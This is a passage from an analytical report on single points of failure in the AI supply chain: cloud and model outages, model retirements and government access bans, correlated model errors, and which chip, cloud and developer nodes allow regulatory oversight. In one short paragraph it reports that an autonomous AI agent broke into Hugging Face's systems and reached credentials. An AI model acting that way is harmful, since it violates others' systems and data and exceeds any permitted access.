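| AWS Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Days for many customers; months for the sites | None known | No major model known |
| AWS Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling failure | Several hours; about 7 at Coinbase | None known | Amazon SageMaker |
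| Google London, October 2026 | Underground cable fault, then a switching error | About 6 hours | None known | No major model known |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Software defect under heavy load | Almost 24 hours | "Millions", according to a reseller | Microsoft 365 Copilot |

### What a map of firms would have predicted

Network centrality does well on a map of firms. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all had large outages, and each appears near the top of at least one of Cen and colleagues' rankings. But neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike appears near the top of any ranking, even though Cloudflare's failure cut off two of the most widely used AI models.

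Concentration was a worse predictor of the outages. Cloud computing has the second-lowest HHI of the ten steps compared earlier, so an analyst who started with the highest scores would have reached it almost last. The index measures shares of the whole market and doesn't account for how hard it is for individual customers to switch providers. Most customers affected by an outage can't change clouds within a few hours.

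The ESRI rule for replacing suppliers has the same problem with time here as it had with car chips. AWS has roughly 30% of the market, so the rule sets the difficulty of replacing it at 30/70, or 0.43. The rule therefore predicts that a company with all its computing on AWS would lose 43% of its output if AWS disappeared. In October 2025, some such companies lost all their output for several hours, which is about 0.1% of a year, while others hardly noticed the outage.

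Identifying the right provider is also of limited use here, because a regulator who knew that AWS was important would still not have known to ask about DNS records.

### What a map of services would add

A map of regions comes closer to predicting the outages, and the data for it are public. AWS has published summaries of its most serious incidents, 18 of them between April 2011 and October 2025. At least 11 were in Northern Virginia, including five of the six since 2020. A summary from September 2015 describes a DynamoDB failure there. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) found that Virginia's record in 2025 was nearly three times worse than the next-worst AWS region's. So both the region and the service had failed before, like the Renesas factory that closed in 2011 and again in 2021.

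An analyst would have needed a map of AWS's internal services to find the record itself, and outsiders don't have one. On such a map, the record would have very many descendants, though its betweenness could be zero, like the lithography maker's in the ten-node example. Outsiders can measure only symptoms. ThousandEyes detected lost data at the edge of AWS's network within minutes, but AWS's engineers had to explain the cause.

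Amazon's engineers had access to the internal design and still didn't prevent the outage. A complete map would have shown that losing the record would be serious, but not that two Enactors could erase it. Microsoft was in a similar position, having run its load tests on the wrong machines.

Simulating failures on real systems is therefore probably the most promising method inside a cloud company. After the outage, AWS said it would build tests of server lease recovery, the step for which it had no procedure. A regulator could ask for the results of such tests without seeing a map of every service. The tests would work best for failures that someone has already thought of.

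### More failures, or more visible ones

AWS's list shows no increase in its worst failures. It has eight incidents from 2011 to 2015, five from 2016 to 2020 and five from 2021 to 2025, while AWS grew enormously. However, AWS decides which incidents meet its criteria, and the count doesn't reflect how long each failure lasted.

Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the last year and about 8 hours in the previous four years combined. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found better availability across the large clouds but worse extreme cases. Google and Microsoft both had outages that spread across many regions and took down even customers who had planned to switch regions.

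Two broader outage counts can't show whether size makes a cloud provider less reliable, because neither compares large providers with small ones of similar age and complexity. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025 (So Far)* (2025) reports that ThousandEyes recorded 1,304 network outages worldwide in May 2023, 822 in May 2024 and 1,843 in May 2025. IncidentHub counted 4,723 incidents at 86 cloud providers in the first half of 2026, but its total mixes minor incidents with major ones.

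Concentration makes the same amount of downtime more visible. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own servers, and each is down for 15 hours a year at random times. On average, fewer than two are down at once, and customers can turn to the others. If all 1,000 use one cloud with the same 15 hours of downtime, they all go down together and customers have nowhere else to go, even though each company is as reliable as before.

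The risk may also have risen recently, because AI models have found thousands of security flaws and hurried repairs can introduce new faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and the American aviation authority within about a week. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before. A link between the patching and the outages is plausible, but one week of outages is weak evidence for it. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, and the aviation authority's contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

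### Using several clouds

A company that can run on either of two clouds goes down only when both fail. At 99.95% availability, each cloud is down for about 4.4 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the expected time with both down is

$$0.0005^2 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx 8 \text{ seconds a year.}$$

But if one failure in ten comes from something both clouds share, the two are down together for about a tenth of 4.4 hours, or 26 minutes. That is 200 times longer than if their failures were independent. A second cloud still helps a great deal, but the shared parts then account for nearly all the remaining risk.

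Several of these outages came from shared parts. CrowdStrike's update would have crashed a company's Windows machines in every cloud it used, and a website behind Cloudflare was unreachable no matter where its servers were. Suppliers can also depend on each other without their customers knowing. In June 2025, part of Cloudflare's storage ran on Google Cloud, so Google's failure disrupted some Cloudflare services for two and a half hours, including for customers whose servers were at AWS.

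On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and it apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a common cause.

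Moving to another region of the same cloud is usually simpler than moving to another cloud. The table shows which prepared backup would probably have kept a typical customer running. (Microsoft 365 is missing because customers can't move it to someone else's cloud.)

| Outage | Another zone | Another region | Another cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | No | No, if it ran the same security software |
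| Google Cloud, June 2025 | No | No | Yes, unless it relied on the affected Cloudflare services |
| AWS Virginia, October 2025 | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Azure Front Door, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | No | No | No, without a second content-delivery network |
| AWS Gulf, 2026 | No | Yes, outside the Gulf | Yes, outside the Gulf |
| AWS Virginia, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google London, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

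A second region would have been enough in four of the eight outages, and a second cloud in only two more. In October 2025, for example, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Running on two clouds also means maintaining two sets of software and keeping data consistent across both clouds, and a rarely used backup may fail when it is needed. ThousandEyes recommends using several clouds only for critical work.

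For AI the extra computing is a bigger obstacle. If a provider spreads its work evenly over $n$ clouds and wants to survive the loss of any one, the remaining $n-1$ must carry everything, so the total capacity it needs is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}$$

times its normal load. A service that needs 100,000 processors would have to rent 200,000 across two clouds, or 150,000 across three. A website can avoid most of this cost by renting ordinary servers when it needs them. AI hardware is "specialized, expensive, and capacity constrained", as ThousandEyes put it in a passage quoted by CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), and a provider can't add it nearly as fast. While packaging and memory are short, a processor kept idle as a backup is also one that nobody else can use.

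A lab can reduce the waste by giving the spare processors work that can wait, such as training, and pausing that work in an emergency. This works best if both clouds use similar chips, because moving a model to a different chip design takes time.

Businesses that only buy access to a model have a cheaper option, which is to hold accounts with more than one seller of it. A company that uses GPT-6 Astra through Azure could switch to OpenAI's API or Amazon's Bedrock if Azure failed. But many other Azure customers would probably try to switch at the same time, and the remaining sellers might not have enough spare processors for all of them.

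## Are model weights and model APIs points of failure?

An account with a second model provider protects a business only if the second model can do the same job as the first. People disagree about how often it can. Some think so many products depend on a few models that a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic would disrupt much of the software industry. Others think models are the easiest layer of the chain to replace, because several companies sell similar ones and an application can switch by changing a name in its code.

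The evidence is mixed on whether model weights and APIs are points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the five best-connected companies on Cen and colleagues' map. But Akimitsu found less concentration in model usage, with an HHI of about 1,150, than in cloud computing or chips. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also surveyed 170 users of AI chat assistants and found that 82% used at least two models. However, moving a product to another model takes more work than opening another chat window, which takes seconds.

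### How long outages last

When OpenAI's systems failed on 10 June 2025, some customer-service tools from the software company Zendesk failed too. Zendesk (2025) reported that its engineers did not intervene, because the fault was at OpenAI.

OpenAI traced the outage to a routine update that restarted a network program on its GPU servers. The restart conflicted with another of OpenAI's programs and deleted the routes that connected the servers to the network. OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the routes, so its engineers had to reinstall the machines' software. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. The API took 13 hours to recover fully, but even a 25% failure rate throughout would equal only about 3.2 hours of complete outage.

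A year later, a configuration change overloaded a system that ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API all relied on, according to OpenAI (2026). The three products failed together, although they look separate to customers.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. Its *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a short outage in February 2026. The monitoring service Pingoru logged two much longer spells of errors in one week of March, in *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) and *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). The most recent case below comes from IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

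| Date | Provider | Duration | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI | 15 h 24 min in all; about 13 h for the API | Up to 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests |
| 12 June 2025 | Google | More than 7 h | Vertex AI, along with much of Google Cloud |
| 4 February 2026 | Anthropic | 35 min | Claude apps and API |
| 25–26 March 2026 | Anthropic | 9 h 10 min | Some requests to Claude Opus 4.6 |
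| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic | 9 h 46 min | Some requests to Opus 4.6 and, for a time, Sonnet 4.6 |
| 2–3 June 2026 | OpenAI | 2 h 15 min | Some ChatGPT logins, Codex and API requests |
| 25 November 2026 | OpenAI | 4 h 24 min | Some ChatGPT conversations |

All but one of these outages lasted less than ten hours, and most were partial. A customer with a working second provider could probably have avoided most of the harm.

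### Retirements and bans

Providers also regularly retire old model versions, and every request to a retired model fails from its shutdown date. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it. Some of the late movers were probably no longer using the model. Two coders checked a sample by hand and classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product.

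Longer notice helps developers move on time. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days, and 89% of moves off its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% of moves were late. Kim's regression implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by about 60%. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

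A typical application that only sends prompts to a model needed six new lines of code to switch models. Applications with a fine-tuned model, one that the customer has trained further for its own task, needed nearly 700, because the old fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. So models are easy to replace in most software, but developers often don't do it in time. Most developers switched to a newer model from the same provider, and only 8% of the moves went to a different one, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast developers would leave if a provider disappeared.

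A government order can make a model unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and its sister model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so buying it through a second cloud would not have helped. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says customers could still use the company's other models.

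Traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, gives a rough idea of how users reacted. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on the suspension, reports that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later. Its absolute traffic fell by only about 5%, presumably because many users went back to its older models. GLM, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained the most, reaching a 6.7% share.

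It is hard to say how much of GLM's rise the suspension caused. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and would have attracted users anyway. The commentary also describes GLM as starting from zero, but the commentary's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process.) The daily figures are better evidence of how fast users can switch between versions of one model. GLM-5.1 handled 345 billion tokens on 17 June and 67 billion two days later, as GLM-5.2 replaced it.

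Replacing a model can take far longer in a large organisation. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026), and the military got six months to phase out Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping models on a classified network would take minutes, but expected retraining staff to take much longer. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A contractor told Air Force Times that recertifying systems could take months, and Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gave the longest estimate. Some of these people wanted to keep Claude,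 so their estimates may be too high.

### What a router can and can't fix

A router is software that sits between an application and several providers. If a request fails or takes too long, the router sends it to a backup model. It also has to send the conversation so far, because the backup has no other record of it. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests this step by starting conversations with an OpenAI model, moving them to an Anthropic model and then asking about something the user said earlier.

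During development, the researchers tried a Google model as another backup. Their free account allowed 15 requests a minute, but the test ran 100 conversations at once. Requests over the limit failed, and repeatedly resending them added to the load. A business that has never used its backup account at full scale could run into the same problem.

A failure also shifts work onto the systems that are still running, as in Microsoft's outage of November 2026. Anthropic has a 20.7% share of OpenRouter. If it failed and its customers there moved to the other providers in proportion to each provider's size, each would have to carry 26% more traffic, which would be difficult while AI chips are scarce.

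A backup model can behave differently from the original even after a perfect handover. Some replacement models in Kim's data rejected settings that the old ones had accepted. The Air Force Times contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A developer therefore has to retest prompts and safety checks before relying on a backup, but only 4.5% of the changes Kim collected mentioned such testing. Without these tests, a failure can go unnoticed. In one application, the error-handling code hid the loss of the model by identifying every dog as a "Golden Retriever".

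Two providers can also share a weakness. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 cut off access to both ChatGPT and Claude. Two American providers are also subject to the same government. In the same month as the Fable order, OpenAI was under pressure to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Why nobody can recall open weights

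Whether model weights are a single point of failure depends on who has copies of the files. A company that sells access through an API shares the weights only with its cloud partners, so it can end everyone's access at once. If a company publishes open weights, it can take down its own copy and put stricter terms on the next version, but it can't delete the files other people have downloaded. Fortune (2026) noted during the Fable suspension that downloaded models are outside the control of both developers and governments.

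This makes the supply of an open model very robust, but it also makes the model very hard to control. Users keep the model even if its developer goes bankrupt. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in it, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Open weights also solve part of the retesting problem. Several hosting companies can run the same files, so a customer can change hosts and get nearly the same behaviour. A business that downloads its model is no longer exposed to the provider's decisions, but it still depends on the hardware supply chain, because whoever runs the model needs processors, and a large model needs many of them.

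### The hub where people get the files

Most people download open models from Hugging Face, which hosted over 2.5 million public models by February 2026, according to RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*. If the site went down, existing copies would keep working. New downloads would stop until developers hosted the files elsewhere, and software that fetches its weights each time it starts would fail.

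The count of 2.5 million exaggerates the variety, because many of the models are modified versions of others. A model family tree shows these relationships, with a base model at the root and its fine-tuned versions as descendants. In the notation used for suppliers, the base model has arrows to all its descendants. Deleting it would do little harm to those that contain a full set of weights, but smaller add-on files that record only the changes would still need it. A flaw in the base model, however, can pass to every descendant.

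Altered files are therefore a bigger worry than missing ones. RUSI compares this danger to a 2025 attack on a public software registry, in which routine updates spread compromised code to as many as 25,000 projects.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, so the breach doesn't show that an intruder could change the models people download.

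The response to the breach also showed that a model API can be online but unusable for a particular job. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' frontier models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

### The same mistake in many products

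If a thousand products use one model that fails on a certain kind of input, all of them can make the same mistake. Every request still gets a response, so an outage monitor doesn't detect the problem. Spreading the products over several models helps only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

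In the smaller set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, as the regression predicts about 13 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. This makes it harder for a business to find a good backup, because the most capable substitutes are also the most likely to share the original model's errors.

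Forecasts by different models also tend to go wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, out of a possible 1. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters have an average error correlation of $r$, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

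independent ones. For the three models this gives $3/2.54$, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, within the usual human range that the paper cites, would be worth about 2.1.

Both measurements probably overstate the danger. A multiple-choice question may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such measurement depends on what the researchers count as independent and which models and questions they choose. The models tested are also well behind the current frontier.

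Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom the models wrongly score low has few other employers to turn to.

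*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is less critical of everyone using one system, arguing that a system that combines many algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better. Combining them works best when they make different mistakes. If the models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.77, combining a hundred models would help only as much as combining 1.3 independent ones.

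### What a business can do when it loses its provider

The usage HHI is low, which suggests that a business that loses its model provider has many alternatives. But the HHI is based on OpenRouter traffic, of which OpenAI had less than 5% in June 2026, so it mostly misses businesses that buy from OpenAI directly.

Counting by country gives a less comfortable answer. According to Forkast, Chinese models account for 46.4% of OpenRouter's tokens and American ones for 35.7%. Those two shares alone contribute

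$$46.4^2 + 35.7^2 \approx 3{,}430$$

to the HHI, about three times the score by firm. One government's decision could affect many of the alternatives at once.

Chinese open-weight models reduce this problem but do not remove it. If China stopped its companies from publishing new models, foreign users could keep the ones they had, though these would gradually fall behind. An American ban on using Chinese models would be more disruptive for American businesses, because they would have to stop using even the models they had already downloaded.

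A model API can easily be a single point of failure for an individual product, for a few hours in an outage or for weeks after a ban. It is not a single point of failure for the industry as long as competing providers have capacity for the displaced customers. A simple application whose developer has already tested a second model could probably be running again the same day, while a fine-tuned or certified system could take months. A tested model on the company's own hardware is the hardest backup for anyone else to take away. After Hugging Face was breached, it advised other companies to have one ready, in a statement quoted by Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*.

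## Which nodes give the most effective oversight?

When a company runs a tested model on its own hardware, the model is hard to take away and hard for a regulator to notice, because the company doesn't need an outside supplier to keep running it. But most frontier AI still depends on rented or newly bought processors, which come from a small number of chipmakers and cloud providers. A regulator could ask these companies about their customers or attach conditions to what they sell. However, the companies that are hardest to replace often know very little about how people use AI.

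### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish two kinds of power that a government can get from a central node. The panopticon effect lets it watch what passes through the node, and the chokepoint effect lets it cut others off. They use "chokepoint" only for the second. Either effect requires legal authority over the node and the laws and agencies to use that authority.

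Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury concluded that it could demand the data with enforceable subpoenas. SWIFT found these hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist funding.

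Cutting banks off from SWIFT needed more agreement. In 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. When the United States wanted to do this again in 2018, the EU objected. SWIFT removed important Iranian banks anyway, and European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channel.

So much internet traffic passed through American companies that the United States government could watch it without its allies' consent, but it had few legal means to make those companies cut another country off. It does have such means for frontier models, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

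AI suppliers also differ in whether they can monitor the use of their products and whether they can cut it off. ASML could stop a foundry from expanding, but it can't learn from an order for a lithography machine which models the chips will eventually train. Hugging Face can record downloads of an open model but can't take the copies back. A cloud company has both powers, since it knows who is renting its processors and can end the rental. The two powers can conflict, because a government that often cuts customers off gives them a reason to go elsewhere, and it can then no longer monitor them.

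### Why computing is easier to oversee than data or ideas

The best-known argument for overseeing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four reasons:

- Large-scale computing is detectable, because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user.
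- It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed.
- Its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

They rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Computing | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
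| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the contrast between algorithms and chips is convincing. Removing a published algorithm doesn't affect the copies people have already made. Chips can't be copied like that, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's.

The low rating for detecting a trained model is also why Sastry and colleagues don't want to regulate only the use of AI. One copy of a model may need just a few dozen chips, so a regulator is unlikely to find every copy, especially if someone has stolen the weights. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, so it is much easier to notice.

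A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run from its own records:

$$\text{operations} = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of processors, $p$ is the top speed of each, $u$ is the fraction of that speed in use and $t$ is the time in seconds. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 processors, each with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days. The total is about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

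Developments since 2024 have strengthened parts of the argument. The paper's example of an AI supercomputer had 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors and drew about 25 megawatts. The computing equipment at OpenAI's site in Abilene can draw more than 30 times as much. Akimitsu's figures for lithography and packaging show that supply is also still concentrated.

Excludability has held up less well. A chip's holder can refuse a customer, but the exporting country's government can't do so directly. The US Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies could get around its export controls by renting chips in third countries.

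The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to what the finished system can do. Sastry and colleagues note that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by producing many answers and choosing the best. A regulator who looked only at the size of the training run would underestimate the smaller model.

### How few companies would be enough

Oversight through a few companies works only if most frontier activity has to pass through them. If $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the market shares at one step of the chain, from largest to smallest, then the fewest companies that cover a share $q$ of the market is

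$$k(q) = \min\{k : s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k \geq q\}.$$

Individual shares aren't always available, but an HHI sets a lower limit. If $k$ companies together have $q$ per cent of a market, the squares of their shares add up to at least $q^2/k$, which is what they would be if all the shares were equal. That sum can't exceed the market's HHI, so

$$k \geq \frac{q^2}{HHI}.$$

Covering 80% of model usage, with an HHI of about 1,150, therefore takes at least 6,400 / 1,150 ≈ 5.6 companies, which means six.

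| Step | Needed for 50% | Needed for 80% | Needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1 (ASML) | 1 | 1 |
| Foundry for AI processors | 1 (TSMC) | 1 | 1 |
| AI processors | 1 (Nvidia) | 1 | At least 2 |
| Cloud | 3 | At least 5 | At least 6 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | At least 3 | At least 6 | At least 8 |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | At least 6 | At least 14 | At least 17 |
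| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | 2 (China and the US) | 2 | 3 |

(The foundry row uses TSMC's 99% figure from 2024, and the other rows use Akimitsu's figures. Some of his HHIs are themselves lower bounds, so the limits based on them are approximate.)

At each hardware step, a regulator could cover 80% of the market by overseeing one company, while a regulator of model developers would need to deal with a dozen or more. Two governments could together cover nearly 90% of new models if each supervised the developers in its own country.

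The cloud figures are the least reliable, because they cover all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases. They also miss some frontier training outside the three largest providers, such as OpenAI's at Abilene, which runs on Oracle's cloud. Even the lithography figure is slightly too strong, since SMIC reportedly made fairly advanced chips without EUV machines.

A regulator can also combine reports from two steps. Suppose clouds report 63% of large training runs and developers report 80%. If the gaps are unrelated, the regulator hears about

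$$1 - (0.37 \times 0.20) \approx 93\%$$

of the runs. It hears about half of them twice and can check one account against the other. In practice the gaps would probably overlap, because a developer with something to hide would also avoid a cloud that reports. In the worst case the clouds would add no new runs and coverage would stay at 80%, though the double reports would still make lying riskier.

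### What each company knows, and when

Coverage is useful only if the company has the information the regulator needs. The timings below are rough.

| Company | What it can see | How long before a model is in use | Whose law applies | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Which foundries are expanding | Years | Dutch law; American export rules | Older lithography machines |
| TSMC | Who is ordering processors, and how many | Many months | Taiwanese law; American export rules | Less advanced foundries |
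| Nvidia | Who buys processors, and where they first go | Months | American law | Resale, rental, rival processors |
| Cloud companies | Who rents processors, how many and for how long | Weeks or months, during training | Law of the provider's home country and of the data centre's location | Owned hardware; several smaller providers |
| Model developers | What the model is for, how it performed in tests and, through an API, who uses it | From the first plans onwards | Mostly American or Chinese law | Concealment; moving abroad |

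ASML gives the earliest but least specific warning. A government could use its order book to forecast how much computing power the world will have in a few years, but not to identify a reckless developer. A cloud company knows about a large training run while there is still time to ask questions, and it has less reason than the developer to hide it.

Only the developer knows what the model is meant to do and what went wrong in testing, so the best way to oversee training is probably to collect reports from developers and check them against cloud providers' records.

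Nvidia's sales figures could serve as a further check. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would record where AI chips are. If Nvidia sold 5 million processors and their owners registered 4.5 million, the registry would cover 90 percent of them, but the missing 500,000 would be enough for five clusters of the size that trained GPT-6 Astra. Comparing sales with registrations can show that chips are missing, and inspectors would then have to find them.

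### How existing rules choose their targets

American chip rules select companies mainly by nationality. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this applies even when the company's office is outside those countries.

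The next step was to make sellers and buyers collect information about remote users. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants for certain licences to list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places. The customer receiving the chips must screen its own users, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The rule of 19 November 2026 also covers the rental itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies from the same group of countries. Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Systems that recommend products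 or posts are exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1% of the computing power used to train Astra.

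The rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings. It also applies when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after importing the chips. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A customer might still stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, but training one model across distant sites is usually less efficient.

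The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transactions. In effect, the government gives up some control over American companies in exchange for information. The rule also formally ends an unenforced control on exports of model weights, so oversight depends even more on hardware controls.

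This is an efficient way to monitor cloud computing, because the government doesn't have to inspect every customer itself. But the rule is based on foreign ownership, so it doesn't cover a careless American developer using an American data centre.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers some of those developers. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as having signed it on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and applies only to its signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that its commitments include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

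The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could learn things that no supplier knows, such as the results of a failed safety test. But the companies choose their own auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

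Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves", but the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the three largest clouds, are not among the signatories. Auditors would therefore have no records from an independent supplier to check against what most developers report, unless the developers shared those records.

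European financial regulators choose which technology companies to oversee by how much damage their failure would do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors use the registers to identify critical providers. They consider how many financial firms rely on a provider, how important those firms are, whether the service supports critical work and how hard it would be to replace. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes.

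In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a provider whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or public confidence in it. The provider must then test how it would handle severe disruption and report serious incidents to the financial regulators.

Of all these rules, the European and British ones come closest to searching for single points of failure. The EU's registers also contain private contracts, which Cen and colleagues had to leave out of their map. AI regulators could copy this approach, but the current rules concern the reliability of financial services, so a supervisor might learn whether a bank could survive a cloud outage and nothing about a dangerous training run in the same data centre.

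### Do rules for model developers reach users?

Overseeing a few large developers would be much easier than overseeing thousands of products built on their models. Whether this protects users depends on how a rule's effects change between the developers and those products.

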